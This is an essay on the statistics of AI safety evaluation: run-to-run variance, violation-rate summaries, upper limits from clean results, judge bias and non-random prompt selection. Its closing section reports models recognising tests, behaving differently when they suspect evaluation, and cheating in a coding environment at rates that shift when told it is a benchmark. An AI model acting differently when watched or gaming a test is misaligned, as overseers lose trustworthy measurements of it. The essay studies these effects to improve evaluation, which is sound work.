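The scoring method can affect how much results vary between runs more than the AI model does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some answers again from the same online services at temperature zero. On Do-Not-Answer, which is scored by a classifier, a service typically disagreed with its own earlier results on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which compares each answer with reference answers and applies a threshold, it typically disagreed on 25%. A disagreement rate of 25% implies a run variance of 0.125. The total variance of a yes-or-no result cannot exceed 0.25, so at least half of the variance in a typical AI model's TruthfulQA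 results came from chance differences between runs.

| Data | Two runs disagree on | Run variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, refusals | 1.0–4.3% of items | 0.005–0.022 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, Do-Not-Answer | 2.8% (median) | 0.014 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 25% (median) | 0.125 |
| V³AST-Bench, coding agents | 6–16%, depending on the AI model | 0.03–0.08 |

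Larsen found that at temperature one the verdict changed between seeds for 19.4% of prompts on average, well above the rate at temperature zero. This figure is not comparable with the table, because it counts any change among five runs, which is more likely than a change between two. A single run agreed with the verdict from many runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one, and this agreement rate is more useful to evaluators than the 19.4% figure.

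### The average rate and the chance of at least one violation

The last row of the table comes from *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents. It has 212 scenarios in which an agent can cause harm while doing ordinary software work, for example by sending passwords to an outside server. A program, not an AI judge, checks whether the harm occurred. Each scenario has a harmless twin, and the scenario counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts. This prevents an agent from appearing safe just because it cannot do the work.

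Feng and colleagues ran each scenario four times and counted it as a failure if harm occurred in any run. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 20.9% of its scenarios with the Claude Code scaffold. The violation rate used so far is instead the average over all runs.

Suppose AI models D and E both have a violation rate of 10%. D always answers unsafely on one item in ten and never on the others. E has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer on every item.

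| Share of items counted as failures | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 10% |
| At least one unsafe answer in 5 runs | 10% | 41% |
| At least one unsafe answer in 20 runs | 10% | 88% |
| Most of 5 runs unsafe | 10% | 0.9% |

D and E have the same average violation rate. D looks much safer if a single violation counts as a failure, but E looks much safer if an item fails only when most runs violate. Even if D's rate were 12%, so that the average favoured E, D would still have fewer items with at least one violation in five runs. The average describes what happens when users each ask once. The chance of at least one violation matters more when an attacker can keep trying, but that figure means little without the number of attempts.

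*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts at one item as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. If *p* is 1%, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60%. Applying the formula to an AI model's average rate over all items gives the highest possible value for the average chance across those items. The actual average is that high only if every item has the same rate, as for E.

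Real agents are closer to D. Across its four scaffolds, Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of runs. If every run had independently carried that risk, harm would have occurred at least once in 57% of the pairings of scenario and scaffold, but it did so in 25.4%. Of the 769 pairings, each run four times, 574 never led to harm, 103 led to harm every time, and 92 gave mixed results.

Two other AI models in the study had nearly the same average rate but differed in consistency.

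| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of harm | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Harm at least once in four runs | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Pairings with mixed results | 15% | 30% |

The gap of 0.9 points in the average rate is too small to rank the two models. GPT-5.5 did better on the measure of harm at least once with each of the four scaffolds both models used, although the sets of eligible scenarios were not identical.

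An AI model can improve by different amounts on the share of harmful runs and the count of scenarios with at least one violation. Feng and colleagues compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on 719 pairings for which both were eligible. On 227 pairings, Opus 4.6 caused harm at least once and Opus 4.8 caused none in four runs. The reverse happened on seven. On the 176 pairings where both caused harm at least once, the share of harmful runs fell from 95.0% with Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.8. The scenario count does not reflect this drop.

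Temperature can also affect the two summaries differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that, for a Llama 2 chat model, the success rate of a single attempt barely changed across sampling settings. But at higher temperatures, more prompts had a non-negligible chance of producing a harmful answer, so taking the worst of many answers gave very high success rates. An attack may therefore appear stronger in such a test only because it had more attempts.

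A logistic regression fitted to repeated runs can estimate both summaries by calculating 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for each item and averaging the results, but it needs to include the item-by-model interaction. Without the interaction, an AI model's risk looks more evenly spread over the items than it is, and the estimated chance of at least one violation will usually be too high. Data with one run per cell cannot distinguish D from E.

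Predictions beyond the observed number of runs are less reliable. A beta distribution fitted to the Opus 4.8 results reproduces the 25.4% for four runs and predicts 37% for 100 runs. But four runs are too few to distinguish a scenario with a 1% risk from one with no risk, so the 37% figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The choice of scaffold affected the results much more than chance variation between runs. GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once in 28.4% of its scenarios with Mini-SWE-agent and in 77.0% with Codex, although it completed the same share of the harmless counterparts with both. Qwen3.8-Max did better than Opus 4.8 with the Pi scaffold (18.7% against 27.7%) but worse with Claude Code (33.3% against 20.9%), a reversal that more runs with a single scaffold would not reveal.

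### What zero violations can show

Safety evaluations often find no violations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures for the AI models it studied, which is enough to put an upper limit on the failure rate but not to estimate it.

If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no violations in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*, or 0.15% for 2,000 runs. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper about estimating counts in databases, uses the 90% limit, about 2.3/*n*.

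The upper limit on an event's rate depends on what counts as an independent observation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms in a test of its evaluation method. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% if the 20 components are counted, and 5.4% if the 54 combinations of component and operating condition are counted. Similarly, if a safety evaluator runs 100 prompts 20 times each and finds no violations, the 2,000 runs give an upper limit of 0.15% for the fixed-benchmark score. For the generalised score, the limit is 3% if each prompt either always or never produces a violation, because only the 100 prompts then count as independent observations.

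A few runs put only a weak upper limit on a single item's violation rate. After four safe runs, the rate could still be as high as 53%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that sampling ten answers per prompt will almost never reveal an unsafe answer that occurs once in a million runs. It proposes predicting a lower bound on the number of runs before the first unsafe answer, which should hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

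*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any maximum number of runs, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For instance, 2,000 runs would all be safe 82% of the time if the true harm rate were 1 in 10,000, and 98% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two rates.

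*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* tries to avoid this limit by making failures more common. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to an AI model's output probabilities, measures the failure rate where failures are frequent, and extrapolates back to the original model. This needs far fewer runs, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation.

### How shrinkage can hide a bad category

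Multilevel regression pulls category estimates towards the overall average. This usually makes estimates for small categories more accurate, but it can also hide the category an evaluator most needs to know about.

Suppose an AI model gives no unsafe answers in 11 of a benchmark's 12 harm categories, but one in five of its answers in the twelfth is unsafe. Its overall violation rate is 1.7%. The table shows the estimate for the twelfth category from a linear regression with random effects for categories.

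| Prompts per category | Unsafe answers in the bad category | Weight on the category's own result | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 | 11.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.79 | 16.1% |

With five prompts per category, the estimated variance between categories is zero, so all 12 categories receive the same estimate. This is reasonable because even if the true violation rate were 1.7% in every category, 64% of such evaluations would produce at least one violation, making some category look worse than it is. But the regression treats overestimates and underestimates alike, while an evaluator may be more concerned about missing a real weakness than about investigating a false one.

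Priors in IRT have a similar effect. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate abilities with a prior centred on zero. If an AI model has a 98% chance of answering each item safely, ten items with a discrimination of 1 carry only about a fifth as much information as that prior, so the estimate for a very safe AI model is pulled towards the average. Choosing items whose difficulty is near the AI model's ability, as their adaptive tests do, reduces the problem.

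Evaluators can guard against hidden weaknesses by reporting each category's raw counts beside the regression's estimates, and by giving fixed effects to categories where a single failure would be serious. Each category also needs its own upper limit on the violation rate. With no violations in 240 prompts, the limit is 1.2% for the whole benchmark but 13.9% for a category with 20 of those prompts.

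### Judges as a level of the regression

An answer counts as a violation when a judge labels it unsafe, except where a program can check the outcome, as in V³AST-Bench. Judge errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. An AI model with a true violation rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 4.7%, and one with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 3.9%. The second model's true rate is half the first's, but its measured rate is only 18% lower. More than three-quarters of the second model's flagged answers are safe.

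Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose including the judge in the regression, so that an evaluator can compare AI models and check the judges in one analysis. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and call AI judges autograders. In the notation used here, the log-odds that judge *h* calls an answer unsafe become

αᵢ + *d*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *g*ₕ + *q*ᵢₕ + *s*ⱼₕ

The first three terms are the AI model's level, the item's effect and the item-by-model interaction, as before. The others describe the judge.

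| Term | Meaning | Effect on the difference between two AI models |
|---|---|---|
| *g*ₕ | Judge *h* is strict or lenient with everyone | Cancels |
| *q*ᵢₕ | Judge *h* favours or penalises AI model *i* | Remains, however many items there are |
| *s*ⱼₕ | Judge *h* is unusually strict or lenient on item *j* | Cancels |

The cancellation applies to log-odds, so a difference between two violation rates can still change with the judge's strictness. The middle term is the most troublesome. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the framework, mentions evidence that AI judges prefer answers from models in their own family. With a single judge, an evaluator cannot separate this preference from a real difference in safety.

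Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, so their results show how to estimate such biases but not how large they are in practice. In one example, several judges' scores had an agreement statistic below zero, which would normally suggest that the judges were useless. The regression showed that the human judges were consistently more generous than the AI judges, and agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each judge's general strictness. A low agreement statistic can therefore come from harmless differences in strictness, which recalibration can correct, or from judges who disagree about which answers are worse.

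With several judges, Dubois and colleagues treat the human judges' effects as draws from one distribution and the AI judges' effects as draws from another. The regression can then estimate the average gap between the two groups and use judges who scored only a few answers. Their example has three judges of each kind, which is too few to estimate the spread within a group reliably. Bulut found the same problem with six scaffolds. The regressions in Dubois and colleagues' paper also handle graded scores, such as a severity from 1 to 10. Spagliardi and colleagues instead counted any answer below the top safety grade as unsafe, which discards the difference between a minor lapse and detailed help with a crime.

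Evaluators who use these regressions for safety data should add a random effect for each answer, which the equations in *Skewed Score* don't include. When several judges score the same answer, their verdicts resemble each other because the answer itself was good or bad. Without this effect, two verdicts on one answer count as if they came from two separate runs, and the interval for the difference between AI models can be too narrow.

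The additive terms also describe false alarms imperfectly. As an AI model's true violation rate approaches zero, the regression's predicted rate approaches zero too, whereas a judge who wrongly flags 3% of safe answers will never report less than about 3%. Similarly, a judge who misses some violations will pass some of even the least safe AI model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may have seen this effect. Allowing a minimum pass rate for each item improved the fit only on HarmBench, according to one criterion, and they suggest lenient judging as a plausible reason. To estimate a judge's two error rates directly, an evaluator needs answers with trusted labels, including enough truly unsafe ones. At a violation rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about five unsafe ones, so the evaluator should label more of the answers the judge flagged and correct for that selection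 in the analysis.

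## When the items are not a random sample

A multilevel regression treats a benchmark's items as random draws from a wider population, although nobody drew them that way. Psychologists argued about the same mismatch in the 1970s. In a reading experiment, a researcher might show participants 20 nouns and 20 verbs and compare the average reading times for the two kinds of word. The usual significance test allowed for how the results might differ with other participants, but not with other nouns and verbs. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that such a test supports a conclusion about those 40 words only. To make a claim about English nouns and verbs in general, a researcher has to treat words as a random effect too.

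Clark proposed a test that combines two ratios:

min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

*F*₁ is the squared difference between nouns and verbs divided by its squared standard error across participants. *F*₂ is the same ratio with the standard error across words. Since 1/min *F*′ equals 1/*F*₁ + 1/*F*₂, min *F*′ is the squared difference divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. If *F*₁ is 12 and *F*₂ is 5, both exceed the 5% threshold of about 4. But min *F*′ is only about 3.5, so the evidence is too weak to generalise to new participants and new words together.

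Wike and Church objected in 1976 that experimenters pick words of a suitable length and frequency, often with a hypothesis in mind, rather than drawing them at random. Clark and three co-authors answered in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). Clark held that words count as random whenever the experiment uses only some of the words that its intended conclusion covers.

Psychologists rarely draw participants at random either. They test whichever students sign up and still treat participants as a random effect, so it is consistent to treat words the same way, as Clark proposed. But Wike and Church were right that calling words random does not make 40 chosen words typical of English. The random effect adds the variation among the chosen words to the standard error, but we cannot tell from the data whether those words are unusual as a group. For a claim about English, Clark's standard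 error is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Later psycholinguists accepted Clark's conclusion but replaced his formula. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argued for a single regression with random effects for both participants and words, which led to the dispute over random slopes described earlier. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) had already argued that a separate test across words is unnecessary when the experimenter matches or counterbalances the words between conditions. Benchmarks get part of the benefit of matching by giving every AI model the same items, but the item-by-model interaction remains.

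### Prompts that someone might have written

Evaluators can defend a random item effect in several ways without claiming that anyone sampled the prompts. The most common is to imagine a much larger population of prompts from which the benchmark could have come, as Miller does for error bars.

An imagined population of items is useful only if someone could say how to draw another item from it. This is easy when a program generates the items by filling in templates, or when evaluators pick them at random from a log of real conversations. For handwritten prompts, the clearest population is "more prompts by the same writers, following the same instructions". That population is legitimate, and the standard error of the generalised score is reasonably accurate for it, but it is much narrower than "harmful requests", which is what most readers will think the score covers.

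A comment under Jessica's *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a blog post about generalising from experiments, describes how psychologists exploited this ambiguity. They drew broad conclusions from small studies, but when a replication failed, they stressed how narrow the original conditions had been. One such study made a claim about women in its title, although its participants came from an internet survey and one Canadian university. An evaluator can do the same by describing a score as "safety" in the summary, then as "performance on these 450 prompts" when another benchmark gives a conflicting result.

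Assuming that items are exchangeable does not require imagining that they were sampled. Items are exchangeable if nothing the evaluator knows beforehand would justify treating one differently from another. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable observations behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution, so having no information that distinguishes the items can be enough to justify a random effect.

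Evaluators usually know each prompt's harm category, language and author, and often which prompts came from the same template. They can include this information in the regression as task effects, predictors or extra groups, and then assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences between prompts. Within one category of a carefully written benchmark, that assumption is often reasonable.

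The assumption is harder to extend to prompts outside the benchmark. To predict how an AI model will answer real users, the evaluator needs the benchmark's items and the users' requests to be exchangeable. But somebody chose the items for a test, which is a good reason to expect them to differ from users' requests. Even if the items are exchangeable among themselves, estimates based on them could be wrong for other prompts.

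### Cornfield and Tukey's bridge

Cornfield and Tukey (1956) took a third approach in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, deriving variance formulas whose assumptions "concern only the selection of the levels of the factors". The formulas therefore hold however the things under study behave. For a benchmark, this means item difficulties need not follow a normal distribution, but someone must select the items at random.

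Their formulas also cover random sampling from a finite population, which places the fixed-benchmark score and the generalised score on one scale. If an evaluator draws *J* items at random from a bank of *N* and runs each one *R* times, the squared standard error of a single score is approximately

(1 − *J*/*N*)(σ_d² + σ_w²)/*J* + σ_e²/(*JR*)

In the earlier worked example, with 200 items and five runs each, the standard error was 0.026 for an unlimited population of items and 0.008 for exactly those 200 items. If the items were a random half of a bank of 400, it would be 0.019. An organisation that keeps a private bank and publishes results on random samples from it can use this formula without imagining a population beyond the bank.

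In a passage that Jessica's post reprints, Cornfield and Tukey compare drawing a broad conclusion from an experiment to crossing a river by way of an island. Statistics is the bridge to the island, which is the sampled population, and knowledge of the subject has to be the bridge from there to the far bank. For example, if a geneticist experiments on flies of one race of one species, the statistical conclusion applies only to that race. The geneticist will usually extend it to the species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects, and that step depends on knowledge of the subject.

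For a safety benchmark, the island might be "prompts that these authors would write about cybercrime", and the far bank "what criminals will ask". No regression can strengthen the second bridge, from the island to the far bank. Evidence about how criminals phrase requests might strengthen it, and so might a study showing that benchmark scores predict misuse in real conversations. Cornfield and Tukey add that it may be worth moving the island closer to the far bank, even if this weakens the statistical bridge. For example, an evaluator could replace 400 uniform handwritten prompts with 100 varied ones from real traffic. The standard error would at least double, but the score would be closer to measuring what people want to know.

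One reader of Jessica's post doubts that the two bridges can be separated, because statistical analysis already depends on knowledge of the subject. Benchmark analysis does depend on it, since someone has to recognise that 20 prompts are variations on one request before the regression can group them. But this is a reason to use subject knowledge for both bridges, and Cornfield and Tukey's distinction still shows which part of the inference a standard error covers.

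### Random effects without a population

In *Random Effects Old and New*, Hodges and Clayton distinguish two kinds of random effects. Some represent draws from a population, while analysts use others only because the formula smooths noisy estimates. Random effects for AILuminate's 12 hazard categories are of the second kind, because those categories are the whole taxonomy, not a sample from a larger set. An evaluator may still include them so that the estimate for a category with few prompts also uses data from the other categories.

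This justification does not depend on how the items were sampled. The evaluator can test it by hiding some results and checking whether the regression predicts them better than the raw averages do. It supports estimates for individual items and categories, though smoothing can hide one bad category, as described earlier.

Using random effects purely for smoothing does not justify the standard error of the generalised score. If the items are the complete set of interest, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items, and only the runs would change. But lme4 calculates the same standard errors either way. In the worked example without tasks, it would give 0.023 for the difference between two AI models after five runs per item, when the right figure for those items alone is 0.011. The evaluator has to calculate the smaller figure separately.

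### Scores for exactly these items

An evaluator who reports only the fixed-benchmark score, the first of NIST's two accuracies, needs none of these defences. The most careful recent treatment of this score is Ye (2026), *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Ye assumes that each item *i* has its own fixed success probability *p*ᵢ and that the evaluator runs each item *n* times independently. In a safety test, a "success" can be an unsafe answer.

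Ye considers two targets, the *m* items themselves and a wider distribution behind them. Ye recommends targeting the items themselves when reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing AI models on the same items or auditing a fixed collection, and targeting the wider distribution when the items stand in for a larger population of tasks.

An interval for the fixed items is valid however the items were chosen, provided the runs are independent. An interval for the wider population of items also requires the items to be random draws from that population. Many intervals designed for random draws remain valid for the fixed items but are wider than necessary. An interval designed for the fixed items must be widened to cover the wider population.

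The usual pooled interval treats all *mn* answers as independent, which can make it too wide for the fixed items and too narrow for new ones. Ye cites a finding from repeated tests of coding ability that it was off by a factor of about two in each direction. By the formulas for grouped data, the pooled standard error is too large for the fixed items by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ) and too small for new items by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation between runs of the same item. Both factors equal two when ρ = 0.75 and there are five runs per item.

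Correlations of this kind are high in benchmarks where each item produces a violation nearly always or nearly never. In Ye's extreme example, half the items always produce a violation and half never do. Every repeat then gives a violation rate of exactly 50%, so the fixed-benchmark score has no sampling error, although a fresh sample of items could easily give 45% or 55%.

Ye's method also gives intervals for quantities other than the average, such as the share of items on which an AI model succeeds at least half the time. It goes through every possible distribution of the item probabilities and predicts the share of items that should have at least *k* successes in *n* runs under each. It keeps the distributions whose predictions are close to the observed shares, allowing only for the run-to-run variation that each distribution implies. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value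 of the quantity among the distributions kept. Ye proves that this interval has at least its stated coverage for any number of items and runs. In the simulations, a simple bootstrap, which Ye describes as the default in practice, fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 settings.

The guarantee sometimes makes the intervals wider. With 32 runs per item, Ye's intervals were typically 31% wider than those of an established method that is valid only in large samples and for one target at a time. With 512 runs, they were 37% narrower. No method can put a useful upper limit on the share of items that could ever produce a success, because an item with no successes in 512 runs might still have a tiny probability of success.

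In Ye's simulations with 1,000 items, more runs also affect the two targets differently. The quantity in the table counts an item fully if its success probability is above a small threshold and partly if it is below.

| Runs per item | Width of Ye's interval for the 1,000 items | Width of the interval for new items if every *p*ᵢ were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.149 | 0.057 |
| 128 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
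| 512 | 0.032 | 0.057 |

Unlimited runs would remove all uncertainty about these items, but the interval for others like them would still be 0.057. Resampling only the datasets had the same limit in the simulation study.

Treating the items as fixed gives an interval that is valid for exactly those items, but few people care about those particular prompts. A developer could train an AI model to refuse all 1,000 of them, and the model would get a perfect score with a very narrow interval while still answering similar requests. For a claim about harmful requests in general, an interval that treats items as random is less misleading, even without random sampling, as long as readers understand that the real uncertainty is probably larger.

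### How prompts get into a benchmark

How much larger depends on how the authors chose the items. Many authors start from a list of harms and write a set number of prompts for each. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. This guarantees coverage of rare harms, which a random sample of real conversations would mostly miss. But it gives every topic the same weight, however often people ask about it, so the average describes performance across the listed topics rather than across real requests.

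Other authors keep the prompts that existing AI models got wrong. OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test mentioned earlier, contains about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading AI models had refused. Such a test is useful for finding out whether newer AI models have improved, but it is a poor basis for comparing them with the AI models used to select the prompts.

Feng and colleagues' benchmark for coding agents has a subtler form of selection. A scenario counts for an agent only if the agent completed the harmless version of it, so each agent is scored on its own set of scenarios. This rule is sensible, but it may leave a less capable agent with the easier scenarios. The difference between two agents' scores would then partly reflect differences in which scenarios counted.

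Benchmark developers also drop items that fail to separate AI models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, excludes questions from MMLU that more than four of eight AI models answered correctly. A safety evaluator with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results would be tempted to do the same, since on many items nearly every AI model passed or nearly every one failed. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts never produce an unsafe answer from any AI model, and two AI models answer unsafely on 10% and 20% of the other 300. Dropping the 700 raises their violation rates from 3% and 6% to 10% and 20%. If the two models' failures are unrelated within the 300, the gap is about 3.4 standard errors before and 3.5 after. The comparison barely changes, but the rates no longer describe any natural collection of prompts.

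Templates and rewording produce near-duplicates. AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out malicious jobs, has 440 tasks, which are four versions each of 110 basic tasks. If results for versions of the same task have an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the 440 tasks contain about as much information as 129 unrelated ones. Treating the 440 tasks as independent would then give a standard error a little over half the correct size.

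### Keeping the prompts that one AI model failed

The bias from selecting prompts that a model fails is easy to calculate. Suppose an author has 1,000 candidate prompts and a reference AI model. The model answers half the prompts unsafely with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5, so its true violation rate is 30%. The author runs each prompt once and keeps those that the model answers unsafely.

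| Probability of an unsafe answer | Candidates | Expected number kept | Expected failures when run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 130 |

On a second run, the reference AI model fails 130 of the 300 prompts, or 43%. Suppose another AI model has the same mix of failure probabilities over the 1,000 candidates, but its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the reference AI model. It fails 30% of the 300, because the selection didn't favour prompts that are hard for it. The two are equally safe, but the benchmark shows a gap of 13 points, or about 3.4 standard errors with one new run each. Counting the run used to select the prompts would widen the gap, because the reference AI model failed 100% of them on that run.

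For an AI model with true violation rate μ and intraclass correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt, the expected rate on the second run is

μ + ρ(1 − μ)

Here ρ is 0.19, which gives 43%. The distortion is much worse when violation rates are low. With μ = 2% and ρ = 0.5, the reference AI model would fail 51% of the selected prompts on the second run, about 25 times its true rate.

Neither a random effect nor more prompts chosen the same way can fix this, as in the earlier example of prompts screened on AI model A. The selection has given the reference AI model an average item-by-model effect of about 13 points. The regression assumes this average is zero, so it adds the 13 points to that AI model's fixed effect.

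Stricter screening increases the bias. If the author keeps only prompts that the reference AI model fails three times out of three, about 63 remain, and the model fails 50% of them on another run. Screening on several AI models reduces the bias. If the author keeps every prompt that at least one of two unrelated AI models fails, each of the two fails 35% of them on another run, and a third, equally safe AI model fails 30%.

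The fixed-benchmark scores are correct. The reference AI model answers 43% of those 300 prompts unsafely and the other model answers 30% unsafely, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the second model is safer in general.

### Weights, clusters and fresh prompts

An author who has kept the rejected prompts can correct for the selection. In the example, the reference AI model would fail 24% of the 700 rejected prompts if someone ran them again. Weighting the two groups by size gives the true rate, 0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 24% = 30%. The author doesn't need to run all 700, because a random 100 of them would give an estimate of the overall rate with a standard error of about 3 points. The correction requires a record of the rejected prompts and how the author screened them, and it recovers only the rate over the original candidates.

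Weights can also correct a known imbalance between kinds of prompt, a method called poststratification. The evaluator estimates a rate for each kind, or stratum, and weights it by that kind's share of the target population. For example, if the 400 cybercrime prompts have a violation rate of 10% and the 50 weapons prompts have a rate of 50%, weighting the two kinds equally gives an estimate of 30%, with a standard error of 3.6 points for independent items. If 99% of the relevant real requests concern cybercrime, the estimate is 10.4%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

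The comment under Jessica's post recommends poststratification because it leads researchers to ask which assumptions they need to apply a result to a new situation, rather than whether the result generalises. Multilevel regression suits poststratification well because it can estimate rates for small strata by borrowing information from the others. But poststratification requires target proportions for the strata, and usually only the developer knows what its users ask. A stratum with no prompts gets an estimate based entirely on the other strata. Weighting also doesn't correct for selection within a stratum. If an author had screened the cybercrime prompts on AI model A, A's rate for cybercrime would be too high under any weights.

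Near-duplicate items can be handled with a random effect for each template and another for the interaction between template and AI model, or with standard errors clustered by template if there are many templates. Either method corrects the error bar for repetition, but the results still don't cover kinds of request that have no template.

Fresh prompts are the best protection against selection on failures. If authors write new items without screening them on any AI model in the comparison, the reference AI model in the example would score 30% again. But even a careful attempt to draw new items from the same population can fail, and this affects scores more than rankings. Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following its original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage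 points, but their ranking hardly changed. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall to noise in a measurement used to match the new photographs to the old.

New prompts go out of date too, because developers train against the prompts they know. Another reader of Jessica's post recalls that computer buyers once generalised too much from a few speed tests that were little like real work. The organisation SPEC has maintained collections of speed tests since 1988, which suggests that benchmarks need continuing work.

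The simplest remedy is to state next to the score which prompts it describes. An evaluator can report "unsafe on 12% of these 450 prompts, with a standard error of 1 point from repeated runs" without making a sampling assumption. Reporting "unsafe on 12% of prompts that our authors would write for this taxonomy, with a standard error of 2 points" does require one, but readers can judge it. An evaluator who also wants to make a claim about real use should justify it separately, because neither standard error supports that claim.

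### When the AI model suspects a test

Even a random sample of real requests would not guarantee that test results carry over to real use, because an AI model may notice that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, covers the institute's tests of AI models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the rounds of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

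*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's system card for the same AI model. In 43% of the transcripts from the automated behavioural audit, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier AI models. But cheema points out that the system card gives little information about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

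Without that information, a low violation rate is hard to interpret. Suppose an AI model answers unsafely in 3% of test runs, but never when it suspects it is being tested. Its unsafe rate in the remaining runs is 5.3% if it suspects a test in 43% of runs, and 75% if it suspects a test in 96% of them. Repeated runs and extra items cannot rule out these worst cases, because every run takes place in a test.

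Two recent experiments changed what AI models were told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and explicitly tentative one, which placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Pairing cannot remove an effect that differs so much between models.

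In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. All six AI models they studied did worse in safety evaluations of agents than in similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its results substantially. Naming a false objective changed them in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the AI models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

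The size and direction of the error depend on the AI model, the test and what the AI model believes the test is for, so an evaluator can't assume that tests make AI models look safer than they are and adjust the violation rate upwards. A regression could include a random effect for the setting, but test results alone cover only one setting, so the regression can't estimate the variation between settings. Hsu and Arnesen's solution is to measure the gap between tests and real use directly, which OpenAI has started to track. Outside evaluators usually have no access to such data, but they can run each item with and without a statement of its purpose and report the difference. An AI model may still recognise an unannounced test, however.

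## When the models are not a random sample

Evaluators don't draw AI models at random either. They test the ones that are new, widely used or cheap to run, and often include several from one developer. The regression for safety benchmarks avoids any assumption about this choice by giving each AI model a fixed effect αᵢ. With a random effect, it would instead assume that

αᵢ = μ + *a*ᵢ

where μ is the average violation rate over a population of AI models, and the departures *a*ᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ_a². This treats the AI models as exchangeable, which is hard to believe of a panel that mixes small open models with the newest commercial ones.

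How much a non-random sample matters depends on the purpose. An evaluator can compare named AI models without assuming that they are a random sample from a population. Smoothing noisy scores works reasonably well when that assumption is roughly true, but predictions about untested AI models depend on it heavily.

### Comparing named AI models

The variance of a paired difference, given earlier, contains terms for tasks, items and runs but no σ_a². Anyone repeating a comparison of A and B would test the same two models, so how the evaluator chose them doesn't matter.

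*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a regression of this kind, with a fixed effect for each AI model and a random effect for each question. With two AI models, its test statistic is exactly the square of the one from Miller's paired comparison. The regression assumes that the questions, but not the AI models, are drawn from a population.

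Comparing many AI models also makes false positives more likely, because each pair is another chance of one. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good AI models and tested all six pairs. Without correction, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

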